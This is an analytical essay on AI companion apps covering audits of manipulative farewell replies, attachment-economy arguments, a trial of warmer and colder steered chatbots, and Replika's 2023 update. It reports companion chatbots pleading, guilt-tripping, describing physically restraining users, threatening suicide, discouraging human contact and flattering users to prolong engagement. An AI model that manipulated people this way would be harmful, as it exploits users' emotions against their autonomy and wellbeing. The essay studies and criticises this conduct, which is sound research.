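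One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued. Winning the chatbot back used up her free messages for the day, so she had to pay for more. Her account doesn't show whether the company intended this, but the company earned money from the argument either way. Another participant thought his $40 was well spent because his companion could relate to his difficulties as an autistic person, which helped his mental health.

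The evidence for levels and paid intimacy is weaker than that for customisation or memory. Rauh and colleagues documented the features without measuring their effects, so it is unclear whether a relationship score makes users feel closer to a character or just gets them to open the app for the daily reward.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, though few do so with Instagram. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that this gives the app a voluntary signal that the user is about to leave. An app that earns money from engagement has an incentive to use that signal to keep the user from leaving.

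De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how common goodbyes are by searching three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions. They found one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 on Flourish, a wellness companion. The figure was 11.8% for 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. In the longest conversations it passed 50%. (Longer conversations also give the search more words to match, which may account for some of the increase.)

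They then tested how six apps respond to a user saying goodbye, sending each app 200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a prewritten farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers classified the app's reply. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

The share of manipulative replies varied widely between apps:

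| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The study's headline rate of 37% (374 out of 1,000) excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the rate to 31% of 1,200. Both figures count each app equally, however many users it has, so neither is the chance that a typical user will get such a reply.

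De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish as a contrast because it focuses on mental health and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them to stay. But one example isn't enough to establish that the app's purpose is the reason, since Flourish may also differ from the others in its model or how it presents its character.

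### Why people kept talking

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with American adults. (They give the total as 3,300, but the final samples add up to 3,458. In the abstract they call all the participants nationally representative, but in the detailed methods they do so only for the second and third experiments.)

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In the third, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

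| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after goodbye | Intent to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | Lets the user go | n/a | 0.23 | 46 |
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | Says the chatbot needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | Demands an explanation | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
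| Fear of missing out | Hints at something still to come | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | Describes physically stopping the user | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, evidently because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five replies kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. The widely quoted increase of "up to 14×" is for messages sent after the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said it wanted "to say one more thing". The multiple is large partly because people who got the neutral goodbye sent almost nothing. The fear-of-missing-out reply produced about three more messages and kept people in the chat for 98 seconds instead of 16.

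Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had wanted to enjoy more conversation. De Freitas and colleagues then looked for feelings that a reply had changed and that were also associated with continuing to chat. Curiosity met both conditions for the fear-of-missing-out reply, since people wanted to know what the "one more thing" was. Anger met them for all five replies, but only when chatting was measured by messages and words rather than time. Angry people seem to have replied quickly and left. Guilt and the wish for more enjoyment explained none of the effects.

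The transcripts are consistent with this. In three quarters of the conversations where people wrote again after a manipulative reply, they repeated that they were leaving. Forty-three percent of people politely softened their exit, as they might have with a person. One participant whose chatbot had described physically holding them back offered to return after eight that evening. Others were less polite, and one told a chatbot named Jessie that it was "going to stop existing lol".

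The second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of chat. The manipulative reply raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, this is good evidence that the reply kept people talking without making more conversation seem more enjoyable. The evidence that curiosity kept them there is a little weaker, because people rated their feelings after the chat, and those who had stayed may have concluded from this that they had been curious.

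The length of the earlier chat made no difference, so this tactic doesn't seem to depend on a bond. It works more like the cliffhanger at the end of a television episode. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, lists both cliffhangers and guilt language as "engagement hooks", but in these experiments the cliffhanger was much more effective. Guilt could matter a good deal more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year and is told that it needs her, but the experiments did not test this.

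People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but intent to quit rose for only three: emotional neglect, pressure to respond and coercive restraint. The fear-of-missing-out reply did not raise it significantly. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people from leaving when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

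These ratings concerned a hypothetical app, so nobody had a companion to lose or a subscription to cancel. Still, they suggest that a company measuring only how long people stayed would keep all five replies. If it also tracked cancellations, it would probably drop the grabbing and pleading but keep the cliffhanger, which held people longest and had no detectable drawback.

### Ending the relationship

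Quitting a companion app might be harder than ending a session. Rauh and colleagues told each of their five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply, while Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's character made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away. Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. The researchers sent each app only one such message, so the responses might differ on another attempt.

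Chen and Hiniker heard from people for whom leaving meant giving up a partner. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to leave a Character.AI companion that had become possessive and told her to change out of a dress before a party. It said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her and deterred her from trying another AI relationship.

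Some companions also discouraged contact with other people, usually less directly. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her and promised always to support her. The participant who visited her boyfriend began calling him her "boy best friend" because her companion reacted better to that. Yet a Replika companion encouraged another user to go out and talk to people, telling her that it would be good for her and that she would always have her companion. *INTIMA* (2025), another test of chatbot behaviour, treats such promises of constant availability as reinforcing a one-sided bond.

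We can't tell from these interviews how often any of this happens. Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted about their relationships. Participants chose which parts of their chats to share. One suicide threat among 16 people therefore doesn't mean that 6% of users receive one. People whose companions accept a goodbye calmly have little reason to post about it, so dramatic endings are probably overrepresented. Still, ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing, so the sample wasn't made up only of unhappy former users.

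The audit gives a better estimate of frequency, but it covers only the first goodbye after a very short chat. Nobody has done a similar audit of break-ups after several months.

### Where the replies come from

The company chose to build the relationship levels, notification rewards and paywalls. It is less clear why a chatbot pleads when a user leaves, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. The pleading could come from written instructions, training on engagement data or imitation of the fiction in the model's training text.

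Some companions protest when users leave, clearly because their written instructions tell them to be jealous or possessive. xAI told its companion Ani to be extremely jealous. Linky has a category of "Yandere" characters, whose love is possessive and sometimes violent, and a user who picks one has more or less asked for it to protest when they leave.

Engagement training could produce the same behaviour without anyone intending it. A reward model that predicts whether the user will keep writing would favour cliffhangers, because people reply to them. But Chai, which described such a model in 2023, had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. Chai may have changed its system before the audit, or its model may have learned other ways to prolong a chat. Either way, its result fits poorly with the theory that engagement training is the main cause.

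Imitation of human writing is at least as plausible an explanation for companions' pleas to stay. Novels and role-play forums contain many lovers who beg each other not to leave, and a model asked to play a devoted partner will tend to produce similar lines. In the experiments, the reply in which the companion restrained the user put the action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play. A user created the Character.AI companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness. ChatGPT's statements about fearing abandonment may also have come from the romantic role it was playing, since OpenAI does not sell it as a companion.

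These causes can also work together. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked at random from the popular characters shown on screen. If users spend more time with clingy characters, those characters may become popular and reach more people, even if the company never trains the model to cling. To separate the causes, researchers would need to run the same characters on versions of the model from before and after engagement training, with and without the company's hidden instructions. The companies could do this now, but outsiders generally can't access the earlier models or the instructions.

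## Whether competing for attachment differs from competing for attention

Phone games and social networks used notifications, levels and daily rewards long before companion apps did. A character that asks the user not to leave is less familiar. Some critics see it as a sign that companion apps are a different kind of business from social media, competing for people's attachment rather than their attention. If they are right, remedies tried on social media, such as screen-time limits, may not work on companion apps.

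### The attachment economy argument

The phrase "attachment economy" gives its title to the Center for Humane Technology's *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026). The Center is an American non-profit that has warned for years about the attention economy, in which social media companies hold people's attention in order to sell advertising. It presents companion AI as the next stage, drawing on the work of Zak Stein, a researcher who founded a coalition to study psychological harm from AI. Neither sets the argument out in steps, but it amounts to something like this:

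1. Social media companies compete for people's time, mainly by ranking posts and videos so that the next one is hard to resist.
2. A companion app gives the user a particular character who replies, remembers and seems to care.
3. People become attached to a character who treats them this way, even if they know it is software.
4. To someone who is attached, leaving feels like losing a person, whereas giving up a feed feels more like giving up a pastime.
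5. Companies earn more when users stay attached, so competition leads them to deepen the bond.
6. The harm therefore comes from the bond as well as the hours, and cutting screen time may leave it untouched.

The first two premises describe the products, and few people would dispute them. The others are claims about psychology and business, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Stein defends premises 3 and 4 in the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*. He argues that attachment shapes who people are, because early bonds become the template for later ones, whereas attention concerns only where people focus. He compares the capture of attention to substance abuse and the capture of attachment to a bad relationship. He therefore advises a heavy user's relatives to stay in touch, help the person see the manipulation gradually, and expect grief, rather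 than cut the person off or issue ultimatums. He acknowledges that there is no established treatment yet.

Stein answers the objection that children have always loved teddy bears by arguing that a bear never tries to persuade a child that it is real, and that it helps the child learn to cope while a parent is away. This argument is good when a chatbot claims to have feelings, but weaker when it plainly says that it is a program.

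Other parts of Stein's case are less convincing. He says that an AI companion never pushes back, but some of the users Chen and Hiniker interviewed had companions that sulked, blocked them or told them to go out and meet people. He also suggests that spending hours trying to read a mind that isn't there can weaken a person's grip on reality, through the brain's "mirror neurons". He offers this as a hypothesis, without trial data, and the six premises don't depend on it.

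### Loneliness as a source of profit

*Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) gives the fullest defence of premise 5. It describes an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a company can profit by prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve. Suppose a man subscribes to a companion app after his divorce. The company keeps him as a customer if he stays at home and talks to his companion every night, but loses him if he joins a choir, makes friends and no longer needs the app.

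Muldoon and Parke's title adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for attachment to something that promises a better life but gets in the way of one. They think AI companions can do this in three ways. Constant affirmation makes the app hard to give up. The company controls the character, and can change its personality or start charging a vulnerable user for parts of the relationship. Easy conversation with a chatbot may also replace friendships that require more effort.

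Some evidence is consistent with this. Muldoon and Parke reproduce advertisements for Replika and say that its maker has explicitly targeted lonely men and people who experienced childhood trauma. The relief companions provide also seems short-lived. De Freitas notes that in his week-long experiment, users felt less lonely after each day's chat, but the benefit did not build up across sessions. Short-lived relief suits a subscription business well because it gives users a reason to keep coming back.

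That is also true of painkillers, though, and we don't usually conclude that their makers are prolonging the pain. Advertising to lonely people shows that a company wants them as customers. Showing that it keeps them lonely would require evidence that users who make friends tend to cancel and that the company chooses features with this in mind. Muldoon and Parke offer a theory of the incentive but do not measure its effects.

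Their account also makes companion apps look rather like older businesses. They compare them to dating apps, which lose customers who find a partner, and to gambling machines. They expect companion apps to follow Google and Facebook into advertising, and cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that the apps earned about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions, which advertising could raise fivefold. Character.AI's experience suggests that this was optimistic. At 44 cents per user per month and two hours a day, it was earning less than one cent an hour in August 2026, even with advertising. (The true figure would be higher if the two hours counted only days on which a person opened the app.)

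Muldoon and Parke leave out general-purpose assistants because their makers have different financial incentives. This is reasonable, since OpenAI can sell ChatGPT to an accountant who has no emotional attachment to it. But most people in Britain who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant, so the argument about profiting from loneliness applies most directly to the smaller group who use dedicated companions.

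### The four markers of attachment

Premise 3 depends on whether people become attached to chatbots in psychologists' sense of the word. Attachment theory began as an account of infants and the adults who care for them. It holds that people have an innate tendency, strongest under stress, to seek out a figure who makes them feel safe. Psychologists later extended it to adult relationships, and some have applied it to celebrities and objects. De Freitas argues that people's use of AI companions shows all four of the usual markers of attachment.

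| Marker | What it means | Evidence that De Freitas cites |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking closeness | Wanting to stay near the figure, physically or mentally | In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily contact; some left the app open while they worked |
| Separation distress | Sadness or longing when the figure is absent or lost | Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet |
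| Safe haven | Turning to the figure for comfort | Talking to a companion relieved loneliness for a while in experiments |
| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore and act independently | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university |

De Freitas and his co-authors found that Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of a favourite app, brand or car, but did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by it. This suggests that they would feel something other than annoyance at losing a good product. However, the users were predicting their reactions to a loss that had not happened.

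The safe-haven evidence most clearly distinguishes AI companions from older technology. According to De Freitas, earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness.

De Freitas considers the secure base the weakest of the four. The six-week study compared students who used the app with others who got no app, so another activity, such as a sports club, might have helped them as much. He also cites a 21-day trial in which Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on users' loneliness or their relationships with other people. If companions don't provide a secure base, users may be getting comfort from them without gaining the confidence to do other things, which would be closer to dependence than to a healthy bond.

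The evidence for the four markers comes from different groups, including paying Replika users, students and people recruited for experiments. It shows that each marker occurs in some people, but not that any one user has all four. Three of the markers are also easy to meet, since many people keep their phones within reach, feel uneasy without them and pick them up when upset.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply attachment theory. *Human-AI attachment*, a theoretical paper, reports that some scholars think much of the research on attachment to AI has drifted from the classic definition. They would reserve the term for people who seek out the AI when upset, are significantly distressed by separation from it and consistently get comfort or safety from it. By that standard, a widower who talks to his Replika every evening probably qualifies, but most people who have tried Character.AI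 probably don't.

### Objects, celebrities, pets and people

Since people can become attached to so many things, De Freitas needs a further claim to show that companions are special. He calls them "hyper attachment objects", which should provoke unusually strong attachment because they combine features usually found separately. He lists seven such features: responding to the person, seeming to empathise, being available on demand, seeming to have an inner life, validating the person's feelings, not judging, and appearing to need care.

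De Freitas credits AI companions with all seven features on the list. A childhood blanket is always available but has few of the others. A celebrity plainly has an inner life but won't ask a fan about a bad day at work. A dog comes closer, because it responds, is usually there, doesn't judge and needs looking after, but it can't discuss the quarrel its owner has just had. A close friend can discuss it and sympathise, but may be asleep or may think the quarrel was the owner's fault.

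The result depends partly on which features De Freitas chose. Muldoon and Parke point out that a chatbot can't share a physical presence, read the subtle non-verbal signs people rely on, or benefit from anything the user does for it. Adding touch and practical help to the list would raise friends' score to match that of AI companions and add a point to the dog's. De Freitas chose features that he thinks intensify attachment and caregiving, which is a fair basis for a prediction, but nobody has established how much each one contributes.

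His comparison also has no category for the people users meet on social media. A friend in a group chat can respond, empathise and need care, and a livestreamer may read out a viewer's name and thank her for coming back. So the comparison explains why a companion may attract more attachment than a car or a film star, but it doesn't show whether a companion attracts more than Instagram does.

### Whether simulated distress makes people want to give care

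Psychologists distinguish the wish to be comforted from the wish to comfort someone else. De Freitas thinks AI companions appeal to both. When a character says it will be lonely, a user who stays is looking after it as well as enjoying its company. If she leaves, she gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need her.

De Freitas uses this to propose a new explanation of how companions might replace human contact: some users may be giving the chatbot care that they would have given to someone else. A woman might skip dinner with her sister because her companion has said it is afraid to be alone, even though she would rather have gone. He thinks that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible, because they have fewer others to look after. The usual explanations are that chatting satisfies the need for company or lets users avoid the unpredictability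 of other people.

Muldoon and Parke object to companions for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a chatbot has no needs, so users miss the satisfaction of caring for someone who benefits. The two accounts are compatible, because people can feel responsible for a chatbot even though it has no needs, and their effort may be wasted for that reason.

De Freitas's account is still mostly a prediction. The farewell experiments give it little support, because curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept chatting, but guilt did not. The reply in which the chatbot said it needed the user should have appealed most to people's wish to give care, but the cliffhanger reply kept them chatting longer.

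Those people barely knew the chatbot, though, and De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on users who are more attached. To test this, researchers could give people a companion for several months, measure their attachment, then randomly assign them a plea or a plain goodbye. If he is right, the most attached users should stay longest after a plea.

His second prediction is that feeling responsible for the AI helps explain why heavier users see less of other people, even after allowing for how attached they are. If this prediction fails, the woman who skipped dinner was probably just seeking comfort, and the older explanations would be enough.

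De Freitas also overstates how distinctive this appeal to care is. He calls it largely absent from other attachment figures, but in his own comparison he credits pets and people with it. The Tamagotchi, an electronic pet that users had to keep alive, made a similar appeal in the 1990s. Unlike a Tamagotchi, an AI companion can describe its distress in words fitted to the user, just as she tries to leave.

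### Attachment or addiction

Critics of the whole idea think researchers have not shown that companion use produces a distinct condition at all. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers on dependence and related ideas. Only 22 reported original data, and Yan rated the evidence in 16 of those as lower-leverage and in the other six as moderate. (Yan worked alone and did not keep complete records of the searches, so another researcher could not reproduce the selection exactly.)

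*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a review with a more systematic search, found much the same problem in 37 studies of problematic AI use. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so they could not show whether AI use had made people lonely or lonely people had turned to AI. Researchers also disagreed on terms. Some treated dependence and addiction as the same thing, while others used "dependence" for a milder problem. One study of "reliance" was really about emotional bonds.

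*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that researchers often adapt questionnaires about chatbot dependence from scales for smartphone or social media addiction, which may confuse emotional dependence with reliance on a useful tool. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his companion might get similar scores. The adapted questions will also tend to make companion use look like social media use, because they cover what the two have in common.

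The absence of a proven "AI addiction" is weak evidence against the attachment argument. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid idea, but Stein also rejects the addiction model. By contrast, *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, a study of Chinese students, describes dependence on conversational AI as compulsive but substantially different from reliance on other internet applications.

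The two models can explain the same behaviour. When Replika removed erotic role-play, many users were angry and grieved. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares their reactions to withdrawal, whereas De Freitas treats them as separation distress.

One test for attachment is whether a replacement would do. A smoker who can't get her usual brand will generally accept another, but a widow doesn't want a similar man in place of her husband. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes a version of this test. It hypothesizes that difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship may predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. It also cautions that a meaningful bond may support a person's life.

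### Which differences from social media hold up

The best-established difference is that on a companion app the other party is part of the product. Most people on Instagram follow or message other people, whereas the review *Human 2.0?* points out that companion use involves no other humans. Deleting Instagram can also mean losing touch with people, which complicates premise 4, but a friend from Instagram can still be reached in other ways, such as by phone. A companion can usually be reached only through the company that runs it. That company can also change how the companion behaves, while Meta can show someone fewer of a friend's posts but can't alter the friend in that way.

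One-sided bonds, however, are a matter of degree. Researchers call a fan's relationship with a public figure "parasocial", and they used the term for television audiences long before they applied it to influencers. *Loneliness to consumption intention* describes companion apps as an extension of such bonds, since the characters can reply at once and tailor their replies to the user. A companion can answer all its users every night, which an influencer with a million followers can't do, and this probably makes attachment more common or stronger. But fans already become attached to people who don't know them, as when a fan cries because a favourite streamer retires.

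Business methods overlap even more. Companies in both industries count daily users, time spent and return visits, and run A/B tests to raise those numbers. Scientific American reports that companion apps delay some replies at random, because unpredictable rewards keep people hooked. Such rewards are also a standard explanation of why people keep checking their feeds. According to attachment theory, the delays could work for a different reason, or for both reasons, since people become anxious and seek more reassurance when someone they rely on responds inconsistently.

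Shared measures don't show that the harms are the same. A library and a betting shop both count their visitors.

The claim that companions hold people more powerfully than attention-based products do is still conjecture. In the 21-day trial that De Freitas cites, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion at a follow-up four weeks later. The participants had not chosen their companions or spent months shaping them, so the result is weak evidence about devoted users, but it does count against calling companions inherently addictive. There is even less evidence for Stein's claim that companions alter a person's identity and lasting capacity for trust. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) is more cautious, presenting links from design to lost autonomy and poorer human relationships as hypotheses for others to test.

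The claim about screen time falls in between. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people chatted for only five to ten minutes a day, yet the chatbot's manner still affected attachment. A time limit alone therefore won't prevent a bond. It might slow one down, since Akbulut and colleagues found that closeness depended more on repeated conversation than on personalisation. Someone who is already attached could keep to an hour's limit and still spend the evening missing the companion. A trial comparing shorter sessions with a less affectionate character would show which helps more, and the answer may well differ between a new user and someone who has had the same companion for two years.

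## How use turns into dependence

To tell whether a user is dependent on a companion chatbot, researchers need to separate how much she enjoys it from how strongly she wants to go back to it. Someone who has talked to the same companion for two years may miss it when the app is down simply because she enjoys it.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from "wanting", the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, so a man who gets bored with a television series stops watching it. But sometimes wanting grows while liking fades, as when a smoker craves cigarettes more than she did at 18 but enjoys them less.

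A gap between wanting and liking can be a sign of dependence, because enjoyment no longer explains why the person keeps going back, but it isn't proof. People go running in January without much enjoying it because it does them good, and a couple may feel less excitement after ten years together yet miss each other more. A researcher who finds that wanting has risen while liking has fallen therefore needs to check whether the person is getting some other benefit.

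### A trial of warmer and colder chatbots

Kirk and colleagues measured all three in a month-long trial. They signed up 2,028 British adults to chat with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them reached the final session. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with an AI and were due to answer a second survey about a month later.

The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to one of five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with memory.

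To make the five versions, they changed the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes on the way from the user's message to its reply. They collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, one of which sought a relationship with the user while the other avoided it. They then searched for a list of numbers, v, that made the warmer reply more likely when they added it to the activations and less likely when they subtracted it. If A stands for the original activations, the steered version uses:

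A′ = A + λv

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of v to add. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model as it was and negative values make it colder. The real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose A were just three, (2, 5, 1), and v were (1, −1, 0.5). With λ at 0.5 the model would continue from (2.5, 4.5, 1.25), and with λ at −1 it would continue from (1, 6, 0.5).

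Kirk and colleagues steered the model because a user can talk a chatbot out of its instructions, though simply telling it to be warm would have been easier. They simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

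Steering also raised the model's score on a sycophancy test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, settings slightly beyond those in the trial. The warmer chatbots were probably more sycophantic too, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### What changed over four weeks

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the relationship-avoiding ones. The fall does not mean that people had stopped enjoying the relationship-seeking versions, which they still rated as more engaging.

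The measures of attachment did not fade in the same way. This table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, in points out of 100:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, over the whole month | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.34 |
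| Separation distress | +6.04 |
| Relying on it for advice or wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.71 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |

Over the month, separation distress rose among users of every version, and people felt less and less understood. Both changes were faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues argue that the loss of felt understanding distinguishes this pattern from a maturing friendship, in which excitement fades but the sense of mutual understanding grows.

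They also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Although saying goodbye took time, 44% chose to do it. Those who did had reported far more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36). However, participants overall were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because unexpectedly many said goodbye to the coldest version, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the ratings.

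Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, below the warmest setting. People reacted less well to the warmest version, possibly because it claimed more feelings and experiences than they would accept from a machine. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their model at λ = 0.28. Because engagement and attachment peaked at the same level, a company that tests different levels of warmth to maximize engagement may end up close to the level that creates the most attachment, even if attachment is not its aim.

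The length of such tests matters too. A company that collects ratings after a single conversation will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later. Longer tests would correct this if the company measured enjoyment. If it measured return visits, they might still favour warmth, because the desire to return could grow as enjoyment falls. (The trial can't settle this, since it paid people to come back.)

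### No detectable benefit to wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the month. People with warm chatbots fared no better or worse than people with cold ones. The trial was large enough to show that any average difference in emotional or social health was unlikely to exceed about a tenth of a standard deviation. The warm versions put people in a slightly better mood straight after a chat, but this effect also shrank over the month.

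The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. People who spent the month talking about their own lives finished 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who debated policy, even though they came to rely on the chatbot more.

This could mean that personal conversations did a little harm or that political ones did some good. The second explanation seems more likely, because people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than the single-session group, while people who discussed their own lives for a month had about the same. People were also more likely to say goodbye after a month of chats than after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of chats or a single session, so other differences between the groups could have produced either result.

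### From an odds ratio to one more person in 23

Opposite responses can cancel out in an average, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends in liking and wanting for each participant. Liking meant how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and wanting meant separation distress.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

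In one study, 23.0% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. People with a relationship-seeking chatbot were more likely to fit this profile than people with a relationship-avoiding one (odds ratio 1.28). The researchers calculate that this amounts to one additional case for every 23 people given the relationship-seeking chatbot.

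The odds of something are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it does not happen to. To turn an odds ratio into extra cases, we also need to know how common the profile was with the colder chatbots. The 23.0% is an average for the whole trial, including people with warm chatbots, so the rate with cold ones should be a little lower. A rate of 21% fits the published result:

- Odds with a cold chatbot: 0.21 ÷ 0.79 = 0.266
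- Odds with a warm chatbot: 0.266 × 1.28 = 0.340
- Share of people with a warm chatbot who fit the profile: 0.340 ÷ 1.340 = 0.254
- Additional cases per person: 0.254 − 0.210 = 0.044
- People per additional case: 1 ÷ 0.044 = about 23

(Starting from 23.0% instead would give one additional case for roughly every 21 people.)

Out of 100 people given a warm chatbot, about 25 would fit the profile, but 21 of those 25 would also have fitted it with a cold one. The effect was larger for people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot, which is closer to how people use companion apps. This group had one additional case for every 11 people, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot.

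The 23% figure counts everyone whose sadness rose and enjoyment fell, however slightly, so it is not the share of people who became dependent. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. The question asked whether people felt "sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and some may have been sorry that an enjoyable, paid study was ending. Random assignment deals with this problem when comparing warm and cold chatbots, but it doesn't make the 23% figure more reliable.

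No clinician diagnosed anyone, and the profile does not show whether a person tried to stop using AI and couldn't. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that the studies did not demonstrate a distinct behavioural addiction and that people's involvement varies widely.

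The trial may also underestimate the effects on devoted users. All its participants were adults, who chatted briefly on set topics with a model they had not chosen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average, though that could be because unhappy people use it more.

### When Replika changed its companions

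People in the trial knew when it would end, whereas users of companion apps may learn of a change only when their companion starts behaving differently.

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Companions that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

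De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023 for *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the update to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. They found no similar shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the 2023 update very probably caused the shift.

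Much of the sadness was about losing the companion itself. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. They judged that 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and that 40 linked it to the total loss of the user's Replika.

The evidence on mental health is thinner. Posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, only 0.65% of all posts after the change. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321. Some users had paid for a feature that Luka then took away, so part of the backlash was an ordinary customer complaint.

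Negative posts were still unusually common on almost every day until the data ended in late February, so the study can't show how long people grieved. That duration matters for telling attachment from dependence. A woman who is miserable for two weeks and then starts seeing her friends again was attached to her Replika. If she still can't sleep or work months later, dependence becomes more plausible.

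### Why an update can feel like a loss

De Freitas and colleagues think people grieve after an update when they no longer see the companion as the same individual. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of the people in each group also read that they could return to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn, out of 100:

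| | Could not go back | Could go back |
|---|---|---|
| **Companion unchanged** | 8 | 16 |
| **Companion turned cold** | 51 | 39 |

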